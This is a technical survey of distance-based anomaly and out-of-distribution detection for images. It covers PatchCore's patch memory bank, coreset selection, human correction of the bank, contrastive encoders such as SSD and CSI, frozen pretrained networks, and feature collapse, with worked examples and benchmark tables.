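A detector that stores one vector per image can easily miss a thin scratch on a metal part. The network computes a vector for each position in a grid over the image, but the usual representation averages these vectors, and a scratch changes only a few of them. Suppose the grid has 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and a scratch moves four vectors by a distance of 10 in the same direction. The average then moves by 40/784, or about 0.05. If the averages of two flawless parts typically differ by 0.5, the detector cannot reliably distinguish the scratch from ordinary variation.

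One solution is to store the 784 vectors separately and compare individual patches. If flawless patches usually lie within a distance of 3 from some stored patch, a patch whose vector has moved by 10 will normally stand out.

The last layers of an image classifier are also specialised for recognising objects, and a scratched bottle belongs to the same class as an intact one. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, therefore took their vectors from the middle of the network. Their detector, PatchCore, appeared at a conference in 2022 and became a standard baseline for finding manufacturing defects.

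Two earlier methods, SPADE and PaDiM, also compared parts of images. SPADE stored features from several layers, but comparing all of them took too long, so it first used whole-image representations to select similar training images. A poor selection could spoil the detailed comparison. PaDiM stored only the mean and covariance matrix of the vectors at each grid position. It measured the Mahalanobis distance to that mean, which works best if every product sits in the same place in the picture.

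### From normal images to an anomaly map

PatchCore needs only pictures of flawless products and a network trained on ImageNet, which it leaves unchanged.

1. Run each normal image through the network, a WideResNet-50, and take the outputs of the second and third of its four blocks. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, these are a 28 × 28 grid of vectors with 512 entries and a 14 × 14 grid of vectors with 1,024 entries.
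2. Average each vector with its eight neighbours in the grid. The result covers a slightly larger area and changes less when the product shifts a little, while the grid keeps its resolution.
3. Stretch the coarser grid to 28 × 28 and combine the two vectors at each position.
4. Put the vectors from all images and all positions into one memory bank.
5. Reduce the bank to a coreset with the greedy algorithm.
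6. Compute the 784 vectors of a new image in the same way, and find the distance from each one to its nearest stored vector. The largest of these distances is the basis of the image's score.

For a new image with patches p and a bank of stored vectors m, the score before any adjustment is

s* = max_p min_m ‖p − m‖.

PatchCore then adjusts the score for rare neighbours. Let p* be the patch with the largest distance and m* its nearest stored vector. The adjusted score is

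s = (1 − exp(s*) / Σ exp(‖p* − m‖)) · s*,

where the sum runs over m* and its nearest neighbours in the bank, b vectors in total. Suppose b = 3 and s* = 2. If the other two stored vectors are at distances of 2.1 and 2.2 from p*, the factor is 0.70 and the score is 1.40. If they are at 4 and 5, m* is an isolated vector, the factor is 0.96 and the score is 1.93. Lying near an unusual stored patch is thus weaker evidence that the new patch is normal.

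The adjustment has little effect when b is large. No stored vector is closer to p* than m* is, so the factor always lies between 1 − 1/b and 1. With b = 9, the adjustment lowers a score by at most 11%. Roth and colleagues found the adjusted score more robust, but in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026) ran PatchCore without the adjustment and got practically the same accuracy as the original paper.

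The patch distances also show where the defect is. PatchCore arranges them in the patches' original grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths it slightly. This produces an anomaly map in which a scratch should appear as a bright line.

### Results on MVTec AD

MVTec AD is the usual benchmark for this task. It has 5,354 images in 15 categories: ten objects, such as screws and toothbrushes, and five textures, such as leather. The training images show only flawless products, and each category is a separate problem with its own memory bank.

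Roth and colleagues reported that PatchCore achieved an average image-level AUROC of 99.1% with 25% of the bank, and 99.0% with either 10% or 1%. SPADE had reached 85.5%, and PaDiM had reached 95.3%, or 97.9% when its network was chosen for the task. Combining three larger networks and using bigger images raised PatchCore's result to 99.6%.

The coreset also reduced the time per image, including the network's computation, from 0.6 seconds with the whole bank to 0.22 seconds with 10% of it and 0.17 seconds with 1%. An approximate search through the whole bank, with an AUROC of 98.0%, was slower and less accurate than an exact search through the 1% coreset.

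Much of the full bank was redundant. When scoring the test images, the detector used fewer than 30% of the full bank's vectors but nearly 95% of those in the 1% coreset.

Greedy selection worked better than random sampling or learned proxies, which are new vectors trained so that weighted combinations of them reproduce the stored ones. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results, a random 1% did almost as well as the full set, but gaps in the bank do more harm in PatchCore. It takes the largest of 784 distances, so one normal patch without a close stored neighbour can cause a false alarm. If each normal patch had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the patches were independent, 54% of normal images would trigger an alarm. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but rare normal patches still matter more here than in a detector with one vector per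 image.

Even with an AUROC of 99%, Roth and colleagues counted 42 errors among the 1,725 test images when they used 25% of the bank. Of these errors, 19 were false alarms, which is about 4% of the 467 test images that show flawless products. They also used the test labels to choose the threshold, which a factory could not do. Some of the false alarms were debatable, however, because the images labelled normal showed changes that could be called defects.

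### Building the bank with less memory

Results on MVTec AD are already so close to the maximum that the benchmark can show little further improvement in accuracy. Several papers from 2026 instead try to build the memory bank with less computation or make it easier to correct.

PatchCore has to compute and hold a vector for every training patch before it selects its final bank, even if that bank is small. One factory dataset used by Ferrari and colleagues has 3,801 training images, which produce about three million vectors. With 1,024 entries each, these vectors take up about 12 gigabytes.

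Their version, published in May 2026, goes through the images in small batches:

1. The first pass finds a smaller set of directions that retains 99% of the variance.
2. The second computes the mean and covariance of the shortened vectors.
3. The third rescales the vectors with this covariance and selects a coreset from each batch, repeatedly merging and shrinking the results until 1,000 vectors remain.

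After the rescaling, the Euclidean distance between two vectors equals the Mahalanobis distance between the original vectors. Unlike PaDiM, the method uses one covariance matrix for all positions and measures distance to individual stored patches, so it does not need the products to be aligned across images.

The table compares it with PatchCore and with a version that processes batches but leaves out the rescaling. The factory data consist of three sets of images of medicine ampoules and vials:

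| | PatchCore | Batches, ordinary distance | Batches, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, AUROC (%) | 99.1 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| MVTec AD, peak memory (GB) | 5.41 | 2.61 | 2.78 |
| Factory data, AUROC (%) | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| Factory data, peak memory (GB) | 37.43 | 9.66 | 8.23 |

The paper's abstract describes the factory result as an improvement from 98.1% to 98.6%, but this is relative to the other batch version. Compared with PatchCore, the method was a percentage point less accurate and used less than a quarter of the memory. A larger version with 5,000 stored vectors recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 99.3% with 8.55 gigabytes of memory.

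About 70% of the Mahalanobis distance's average gain on MVTec AD comes from a single category, screws, where AUROC rose from 83.6% to 93.7%.

PatchCore can also save memory by using fewer training images. With 500 of the 3,801 images it reached 97.4%, and with 750 it reached 97.9%, using about 9 gigabytes in both cases. The standard Mahalanobis version reached 97.4% with all the images and 8.1 gigabytes. It took 0.07 seconds per image, compared with 2.1 seconds for PatchCore with 750 images, mainly because it searches a smaller bank. A two-pass variant is stronger evidence for the approach, since it reached 98.4% with 2,000 images and 8.2 gigabytes. This variant reserves some places in the bank for patches that the first selection covered poorly.

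Ferrari and colleagues also replaced greedy selection with k-means averages, which lowered the AUROC on the factory data from 98.6% to 95.7%. The drop again suggests that a patch detector benefits from keeping rare normal patches.

### Choosing images without running the network

Another way to reduce the work is to choose a few training images before computing any patches. *LUMIN* (Yang, September 2026) summarises each image by 18 simple statistics, such as average colour, edge strength and texture. It scores images higher for both typical and unusual values, then filters the best candidates with more detailed measurements. The network processes only the images that remain.

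Yang reports that rebuilding the bank took 14.98 seconds for twenty images per category on MVTec AD, compared with between 251.5 and 5,112.8 seconds for methods that run the network on every candidate. Random selection took 14.96 seconds and doesn't need the statistics, which took another 175 seconds to compute the first time.

The 14.98 seconds are hard to reconcile with a separate test in the paper, in which the detailed measurements alone took 92 seconds with twenty images per category. The shorter time would fit the simplified version of the method, which skips those measurements.

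Random selection was also just as accurate. Yang measures accuracy by the area under the pixel-level precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. With twenty images, the result was 58.98% for the new method, 59.00% for random selection and 59.04% for k-means. Even with a single image, the three methods differed by only 0.37 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

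Yang accepts that accuracy is no reason to prefer the method and emphasises that it always selects the same images, although random selection with a fixed seed does too.

The choice of images can still matter. On the same benchmark, the 25 images selected by Meissen and colleagues did better than random ones. Yang's detector combines the distance to stored patches with a small classifier trained on another dataset of defects. It reached 48.1% with no stored images, so the memory bank accounts for only part of its performance.

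The pixel-level results also show that locating defects is far from solved. On Real-IAD, a larger benchmark with thirty categories and more variation among normal products, the same selection method reached only 42.95% with twenty images.

### Correcting the bank by hand

A memory bank is easy to correct, because adding a normal patch to it immediately lowers the scores of similar patches. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari proposed in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (August 2026) that factory inspectors correct the bank whenever they find a false alarm. The inspector marks the image as normal, and the system adds the image's patches to the bank. It skips patches that the bank already covers well, meaning those closer to a stored patch than the median distance for normal images.

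Abbas and colleagues tested this with banks built from only ten images per category. They held back 30% of the test images for evaluation, because a corrected image would otherwise match its own stored patches. The table gives AUROC in per cent for some of the categories and the average over all 15:

| Category | Ten images | Ten images, corrected | All images, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 73.2 | 90.4 | 82.6 |
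| Metal nut | 67.7 | 92.7 | 90.0 |
| Zipper | 75.0 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| Screw | 46.7 | 67.1 | 87.0 |
| Grid | 68.1 | 71.9 | 86.6 |
| **Average of 15** | **77.8** | **88.3** | **93.7** |

Corrections significantly improved results in 12 of the 15 categories. In the 11 categories where the small bank had been clearly worse than the full one, the corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap. The abstract's claim that ten images with corrections outperform hundreds without them is too broad, because it holds for only four categories, and in two of these the difference is at most 0.3 points.

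The starting point was also weak. With all training images and 1% of the patches, this version of PatchCore averaged 93.4% on the full test set, compared with 99.0% for the original. One difference is that Abbas and colleagues average the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, although using only the nearest is safest with a greedy coreset. This could explain part of the gap and why adding hundreds of similar patches at once helps so much.

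Roth and colleagues reported an average of 93.6% from ten images without corrections. They stored 10% of the patches, or 784 vectors, whereas the corrected detector began with 78. The test images are not exactly the same, but storing more patches would probably be a better first step than asking an inspector to review dozens of images.

When the banks were built from all the training images, corrections significantly improved results in only four categories, by 5 to 10 points, and worsened them in the grid category by 3 points. A second kind of correction dealt with missed defects by removing the stored patches nearest to the defect. In a test on toothbrushes, this made results slightly worse because those patches also represented normal products.

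The experiments used the benchmark's labels in place of a real inspector, so every answer was correct. A wrong answer could do a lot of harm when the bank is small. If an inspector marked a defective product as normal, the system could add up to 784 patches from that product to a bank of 78.

### Unknown objects in road scenes

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) applied nearest-neighbour scoring to images from a car's camera, where an unknown object, such as an animal on the road, has to be found among many familiar ones. These images vary much more than factory photographs, which show the same product again and again.

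Galesso and colleagues used segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or building to every pixel. Unlike PatchCore's network, these had been trained on labelled images of the same kind of scenes. The detector stores 100,000 local vectors from the training images and scores each position in a new image by its average distance to the three nearest stored vectors. Besides random and ordinary greedy selection, they considered building a separate greedy coreset for each class. This keeps the classes in proportion, whereas ordinary greedy selection may fill most of the coreset with vectors from the most varied classes.

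They also combined the distance with a score computed from the network's class outputs, after scaling both with their extreme values on the training data. The next table gives average precision in per cent, which summarises precision over many thresholds:

| Benchmark and encoder | Output score | Neighbour distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly, ResNet-50 | 28.58 | 27.81 | 33.55 |
| RoadAnomaly, vision transformer | 56.39 | 79.47 | 79.78 |
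| StreetHazards, ResNet-50 | 23.87 | 15.30 | 25.09 |
| StreetHazards, vision transformer | 18.16 | 45.69 | 43.89 |

Neighbour distance was worse than the output score on both benchmarks with the ResNet, but far better with the transformer, where adding the output score made little difference. The method therefore depends heavily on how the encoder represents such varied scenes, and storing local vectors is not enough.

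### Defects of arrangement

PatchCore's score depends on which patches an image contains, not on where they are. If one could rearrange the 784 patches of a photograph without changing their vectors, the score would stay the same. A device with two red connectors instead of one red and one blue could pass inspection, because both connectors look normal and the missing blue one has no patch to raise the score.

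Abbas and colleagues say that patch corrections cannot fix cable swap, a defect in MVTec AD, because each part of the cable looks normal and only the arrangement is wrong. This is a real limit in principle, but the cable images are weak evidence for it. A patch vector depends on a larger area than its own grid position, so a wrong neighbouring part can sometimes change it. The original PatchCore had an AUROC of at least 99.3% on cables. The test set has 92 defective cables, and each one ranked no better than chance would lower the AUROC by about 0.5 points, so PatchCore can have had only one or two such failures. Unless swapped cables are very rare in the test set, it must have detected most of them.

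The problem is more serious when the parts are too far apart for one vector to cover both. PaDiM can detect some of these defects because it learns what belongs at each position, but this requires every product to lie in the same place. PatchCore scores patches without using their position, so that a normal screw can lie at any angle.

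## Which network supplies the representation

A distance score can reflect only the differences that the encoder preserves. Galesso and colleagues' results on road scenes, for example, depended heavily on which network they used. An encoder's training objective largely determines which differences it preserves.

A classifier must preserve the features that separate its classes, but its training does not directly require it to preserve any others. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) tested this by merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into two or five groups before training. The images stayed the same, but detectors built on the resulting classifiers became significantly worse at recognising CIFAR-100 images as OOD.

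*Contrastive learning* can train an encoder without labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network then learns to give copies of the same image similar vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones. In SimCLR, the loss for one copy is

−log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)],

where s₊ is its cosine similarity to the other copy of the same image. The sum runs over that copy and the copies of all other images in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose s₊ is 0.9 and there are two other copies, with similarities of 0.1 and −0.2. With τ = 0.5 the fraction is 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. With τ = 0.1 the fraction is above 0.999, so the network has almost nothing left to learn from this example. When Sehwag and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1, AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100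 fell from 89.5% to 85.5%, and at 0.001 it was 66.7%.

The resulting encoder preserves what distinguishes one image from another but learns to ignore whatever the random alterations change, so the choice of alterations is important. Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR on single classes of CIFAR-10 and got an average AUROC of 87.9% with the standard alterations, but only 55.7% without cropping. Adding rotation to the standard alterations lowered the AUROC to 76.5%, probably because the network learned to treat upright and upside-down cars as the same.

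Supervised contrastive learning, which gave Sun and colleagues their best results, trains the network to give all images of a class similar representations. Like classifier training, it does little to encourage the network to preserve differences within a class.

### SSD: one Gaussian and no labels

Sehwag and colleagues' detector, SSD, trains a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on unlabelled ID images. It scales the representations to length one and scores a new vector by its Mahalanobis distance to their overall mean, so it needs no class means.

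The method can also split the data into clusters with k-means and use the distance to the nearest cluster, but a single cluster worked best. Scaling by the spread mattered because the directions along which CIFAR-10 images varied most were the least useful for separating them from CIFAR-100 images. These directions would dominate an ordinary Euclidean distance.

The next table compares SSD with the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier trained for equally long. The values are AUROC in per cent:

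| ID data | OOD data | SSD | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places | 79.6 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9 | 98.8 |

Label-free features do at least as well in five of these six comparisons. However, the classifier's low score of 55.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is due more to the Mahalanobis distance than to the features. Hendrycks and Gimpel's largest-probability baseline reached 78.0% on the same network, which is also better than SSD, so the classifier had learned something useful about these images that the distance missed.

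SSD can also learn from unlabelled images. On STL-10, a dataset with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the 5,000 training images raised AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%.

### CSI: rotated copies as negative examples

Rotation made SimCLR worse when the network had to ignore it. CSI, the detector of Tack and colleagues, does the opposite and trains the network to notice it:

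1. Rotate each training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and treat the results as four different images.
2. Apply the usual random alterations and the SimCLR loss. Two copies of an image at the same rotation attract each other, and copies at different rotations repel each other.
3. Train a small classifier on the same features to predict the rotation, and add its loss with equal weight.

The rotated images serve as artificial OOD data that resemble the training data. To choose a transformation, Tack and colleagues measured how well plain SimCLR could tell transformed images from the originals. Rotation was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 85.2%, and gave the best detector. But the measure is only a rough guide, since cutting out part of the image was easier to detect than adding noise (79.5% against 74.4%), yet noise produced the slightly better detector.

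The basic CSI score is

maxᵢ cos(zᵢ, z) · ‖z‖,

where higher values mean more familiar inputs. Here z is the output of a *projection head*, a small network that SimCLR places after the encoder during training. A new image with a largest cosine similarity of 0.9 and a norm of 10 scores 9, while one with 0.8 and 6 scores 4.8. The full detector computes this score for all four rotations, comparing each with training images rotated by the same angle, and adds the outputs of the rotation classifier.

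CSI keeps the norm that Sun and colleagues remove. Tack and colleagues found the norm to be a strong signal in their experiments. They suggest that training lengthens the vectors of ID images because this is an easy way to reduce the loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss depends only on cosine similarities, which do not change when a vector gets longer.

With one CIFAR-10 class as ID data, CSI raised the best average AUROC from 90.1% to 94.3%. Contrasting the rotated copies raised SimCLR's 87.9% to 91.6%, and also predicting the rotation raised it to 94.3%. SSD reached 90.0% on this task. The gap between CSI and SSD was much smaller with all ten classes as unlabelled ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, where CSI reached 89.2% and SSD, which used a larger network, reached 90.6%.

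CSI's features were no better than SimCLR's for ordinary classification. A linear classifier had an accuracy of 90.19% when trained on CSI's features and 90.48% when trained on SimCLR's. Classification accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to choose an encoder for OOD detection.

Rotation also has to be unusual in the data for the method to work. On texture images, which have no normal orientation, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with noise did better.

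### Using a pretrained network unchanged

SSD and CSI train a new network for every ID dataset. In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) showed that this was often unnecessary. They took a ResNet-101 classifier trained on ImageNet, left its weights unchanged (*frozen*), and scored each new image by its average squared distance to the nearest stored vectors. Two neighbours usually worked best.

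This detector had an average AUROC of 92.5% with a single CIFAR-10 class as normal data. The best competitor, a network trained to recognise geometric transformations of the normal images, had 90.1%. The advantage was much larger with few normal images. On a dataset of flower species with ten training images each, the frozen network reached 93.9% and the competitor 65.9%.

Detection performance depended mostly on the encoder rather than on comparisons with individual neighbours. Replacing the 5,000 stored vectors of a CIFAR-10 class with their mean lowered AUROC only from 92.5% to 91.9%.

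Average AUROC fell to 71.7% when Bergman and colleagues set the much harder task of treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous. A cat that is easy to tell from airplanes may be hard to tell from a reference set that also contains dogs. The paper's formula also uses distances between unnormalised vectors, which may have worsened the result.

Newer pretrained networks do far better on varied ID data, as Mannix and Bondell's results with DINOv2 showed. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports 94.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, compared with 69.6% for SSD. Barkley and colleagues first reduced all images to the same low resolution, so that differences in sharpness could not reveal which images were OOD.

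They compared two label-free detectors on 59 combinations of network and task, covering images and text. One measured the Mahalanobis distance from a new vector to a single mean. The other used a small diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise), trained on the frozen representations, to measure how typical the vector was of its surroundings. The better detector depended on the dataset when the networks were weaker, but both improved with larger and newer networks, and the difference between them became negligible.

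Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. This is plausible for these two detectors, but they did not test k-NN, and detectors using the same frozen features can have different error rates. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on identical DINOv3 features of CIFAR-10 and used the largest probability as the score. On house numbers, FPR95 was low for both the best classifier (0.81%) and the worst (3.18%), but the worst missed about four times as many OOD images.

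A frozen pretrained network can also do worse than a classifier trained on the ID data. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), k-NN on near-OOD data had an AUROC of 65.1% with pretrained features and 75.8% with the classifier's features. Training on the ID data can bring out fine differences between classes that a general-purpose network doesn't emphasise. For images from a new domain, the pretrained features did better, with an AUROC of 99.6% compared with 91.0% for the classifier's.

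### Whether the encoder has seen the OOD data before

A large pretraining dataset probably includes many of the objects that benchmarks use as OOD data. ImageNet, for example, contains several kinds of truck, so when Bergman and colleagues treated CIFAR-10's trucks as anomalies, their encoder had already learned from labelled examples what trucks look like. They call whether this makes the method supervised a "purely philosophical" question, since anyone can download the network for free. This addresses the cost, but it remains unclear how far the results apply to objects missing from the encoder's training data.

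An encoder pretrained on images of trucks can still place a truck far from everything in the reference set, because that set contains only ID images. Pretraining on trucks should, if anything, make them easier to detect, because the encoder has learned features that distinguish them from other objects. A high AUROC then shows that the detector can flag a kind of object that was in the pretraining data but is missing from the reference set. It is much weaker evidence that the detector can flag objects missing from both.

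However, exposure to out-of-distribution data during pretraining does not guarantee good detection. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) found that classifiers built on pretrained networks often failed on such data when the pretraining method gave it low linear separability, meaning that a flat boundary in the latent space separates it poorly. The paper recommends detecting this data in the latent space without using the classifier's decision boundaries, as a k-NN score does.

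Bergman and colleagues expected their method to work less well on images with no similarity to ImageNet. It still reached an AUROC of 92.2% on aerial photographs, but only 82.9% on microscope images of white blood cells, where the competing method scored 60.5%. The blood cell dataset had only a few dozen images per class, so the unfamiliar subject may not be the only reason for the lower result. For a medical or industrial detector, such specialised tests are more informative than a high score on photographs of everyday objects.

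### Which changes an encoder makes visible

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared three frozen encoders on the same data. They were DINOv2, a ResNet-50, and CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset. Besides house numbers and CIFAR-100, the OOD data included CIFAR-10C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the k-NN score with k = 50, with FPR95 in brackets:

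| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.0 (56.4) | 91.1 (43.9) | 92.1 (61.2) |
| DINOv2 | 97.8 (15.7) | 97.6 (11.0) | 86.7 (74.6) |
| ResNet-50 | 97.0 (16.8) | 77.5 (78.4) | 93.6 (39.5) |

Of the three encoders, DINOv2 is the best at recognising new classes and the worst at recognising corrupted images. Bhuyan attributes the poor result on corrupted images to DINOv2's training, which makes its features largely insensitive to corruption. A blurred photo of a dog therefore lands close to the sharp photos of dogs in the reference set. The ResNet is the best at detecting corruption but has trouble separating CIFAR-100's objects from CIFAR-10's.

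Whether DINOv2's result is a failure depends on what the detector is for. In most benchmarks a blurred photo of a dog still counts as in-distribution, so the detector should not flag it. But if the detector is meant to detect a dirty lens or a failing camera, missing three-quarters of the corrupted images is a serious problem.

Bhuyan calls DINOv2 "nearly blind" to corruptions, which is too strong for the k-NN score. The description is based on a different detector, which estimates the density of the representations with a diffusion model and had an AUROC of only 57% on corrupted images with DINOv2. The choice of detector also changes the ranking of the encoders. On house numbers, CLIP was the best encoder with the diffusion model (97.7%) and the ResNet was the worst (76.2%), but with k-NN, CLIP was the worst and the ResNet was almost as good as DINOv2.

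Bhuyan also proposes two ways to predict an encoder's strengths from ID data alone. The first applies blur and noise to ID images and measures how far their average log-likelihood under the diffusion model falls. With each entry of the representation rescaled to have the same spread, it fell by 81 for DINOv2, 282 for CLIP and 4,171 for the ResNet. Across six models, two for each encoder, a larger fall always went with a higher AUROC on corrupted images. This is encouraging, but the test corruptions also include blur and noise.

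The second measures how much of the variation in log-likelihood across ID images is explained by their class. This should predict how well the encoder detects new classes, and its rank correlation with AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.77. With only six models, such a correlation could easily be due to chance.

To adapt the first test without training a diffusion model, a k-NN user could blur some held-out ID images and check whether their distances rise. If the distances barely change, the detector is unlikely to detect blur in use.

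### Which layer to use

Different layers of the same network also preserve different information. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, while later ones increasingly represent whole objects. Sehwag and colleagues compared the four blocks of a ResNet trained with SimCLR and found that the last one separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 best. Dividing the ID data into more clusters improved separation for the first three blocks but worsened it for the last.

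PatchCore avoids the last layers of its ImageNet classifier because they specialise in recognising objects, but this reason applies less to a network trained without labels. To find industrial defects, the detector in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses patch vectors from the final layer of a small DINOv3 network, because these vectors describe the meaning of each patch. DINOv3's training also keeps the vectors of different patches distinct. A layer that works well in one encoder may therefore work poorly in another, even for the same task.

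In contrastive networks, the representation can also come from the projection head. CSI measures similarity on the head's output, where the training loss applies, while SSD discards the head after training and uses the encoder's output.

### Combining layers and encoders

If some changes are visible only in certain layers, a detector could use several layers. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes two early methods that did this for adversarial images. Papernot and McDaniel searched for nearest neighbours at every layer and counted how many had a different label from the candidate label. Lee and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis distance at every layer and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to combine the distances.

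The logistic regression can learn which layers are useful, but it needs examples of the inputs it should detect. A plain average over layers, like that of Bahri and colleagues, needs no such examples, but layers that don't react to a particular change dilute the signal from those that do.

Bhuyan combines three encoders to try to avoid both problems. For each encoder, the method calculates what share of ID images look at least as suspect as the new input, then takes the smallest share. If the shares are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.01, the result is 0.01, so a low share from one encoder is enough to flag the input. The method takes the minimum first over two versions of each encoder's vectors, with and without rescaling, and then across the three encoders. It recalibrates the results between these stages because the smaller of two random shares averages one third rather than one half.

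With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the combination reached an AUROC of 95.1% on house numbers, 94.2% on CIFAR-100 and 96.3% on corrupted images. Compared with k-NN on DINOv2 alone, it was about three points worse on house numbers and CIFAR-100 and almost ten points better on corrupted images. Leaving out any one encoder lowered AUROC on one of the three datasets by 11 to 13 points.

Bhuyan proves that the smallest share falls below a given threshold at least as often as the share from any single encoder. The same is true of in-distribution inputs, where falling below the threshold is a false alarm. With three independent encoders, each encoder's threshold must be about 1.7% to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%. Including an encoder that doesn't help detect a particular kind of OOD input therefore makes the others less sensitive. This probably explains why leaving out the ResNet improved the results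 on house numbers and CIFAR-100.

The combination was less successful with CIFAR-100 as ID data. It reached 80.6% on house numbers and 89.2% on CIFAR-10, while k-NN on DINOv2 alone reached 88.1% and 93.0%. Bhuyan did not try combining the k-NN scores of the three encoders, which would be simpler because it needs no diffusion models, though all three encoders would still have to run on every new image.

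## When the representation does not contain the difference

A distance detector compares only representations, so two inputs with the same representation get the same score, whichever distance, coreset or threshold the detector uses.

Nearly identical representations are almost as bad. Suppose two new inputs have representations z and z′. By the triangle inequality, moving from z to z′ changes the distance to each stored vector by at most ‖z − z′‖, so the k-th smallest distance can't change by more than that either:

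|rₖ(z) − rₖ(z′)| ≤ ‖z − z′‖.

If an ID image and an OOD image lie 0.01 apart in the latent space, their k-NN scores differ by at most 0.01.

Overlap also limits AUROC. Suppose the representations of 40% of OOD inputs follow the same distribution as those of ID inputs. The detector can do no better than chance on these, so even if it ranks all the others perfectly, its AUROC can't exceed 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 100% = 80%. Storing more training images doesn't raise this limit, because only a different encoder can separate the overlapping inputs.

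Such overlap can arise unintentionally, but feature-distance detectors also fail against an adversary who adapts to them. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) found this for a Mahalanobis detector.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to nearly the same representation. Ordinary classifier training encourages this. For example, a network trained to classify six types of tissue in microscope images needs features that separate the six types, but not features that separate microscope images from street scenes, because all its training images are microscope images.

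*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a linear model. Each input is x = y·a + s, where y is the class (+1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is variation unrelated to the class. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix A. Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the size of A's entries. Responding to directions at right angles to a increases the penalty without improving the classification, so the best A maps those directions to zero. An OOD input that differs from an ID input only in those directions gets the same representation.

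Late in training, a deep network's representations of each class often gather tightly around their mean, which researchers call *neural collapse*. The means of C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions, just as three points span a plane. If every representation sat exactly on its class mean, a network with ten classes and 2,048-dimensional representations would use at most nine dimensions and leave the rest empty.

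To measure how far this goes in practice, Yang, Kar and colleagues computed the *effective rank* of the representations,

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the effective rank is 10, and if one direction has nearly all of it, the effective rank is close to 1.

One study trained ResNet-50 networks on eight narrow datasets, including satellite images, tissue samples, food and yoga poses. On six of the datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. For satellite images with seven training classes, it was about 8 out of a possible 2,048. Photographs of rocks, which vary a lot within each class, had an effective rank of about 62 times the number of classes.

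A low effective rank doesn't prove that the missing directions would have helped. The best evidence that they would have comes from DINOv2. With the model's original weights and a Mahalanobis score, the detector flagged only 1.09% of ID inputs as OOD when its threshold was set to catch 95% of OOD inputs from other domains. After Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned the model to classify each narrow dataset, that figure rose to 22.30%. The original model had preserved the differences, and classification training made them harder to detect.

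### The variance-mismatch theorem

A difference can also remain in the representation after training but have little effect on the distance. Suppose each representation has two entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 among ID inputs. Inputs of a new class look normal on the first entry, but their second entry is higher by 0.5.

If the nearest stored vector is usually about 1 away along the first entry, the shift raises the distance only from 1 to √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12. This 12% increase is easy to miss because the gap along the first entry varies from input to input. The shift is much easier to detect with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each entry by its spread, so the same shift adds (0.5/0.1)² = 25 to the squared distance.

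*Beyond the Class Subspace* has a theorem about this situation. It divides the latent space into the high-variance directions that separate the classes and all the rest, and makes three assumptions:

- The ID and OOD representations differ mainly in directions along which ID data vary little.
- Within the high-variance directions, the ID and OOD representations differ by at most a small amount ε.
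- Outside the high-variance directions, the average squared length of the representations is at most τ². The proof needs this for OOD inputs as well as ID inputs.

The theorem then says that the distributions of k-NN scores for ID and OOD inputs are close:

W₁ ≤ ε + 4τ².

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one would have to shift the ID scores to turn their distribution into that of the OOD scores. (The printed bound also contains a constant, which is at most 1.)

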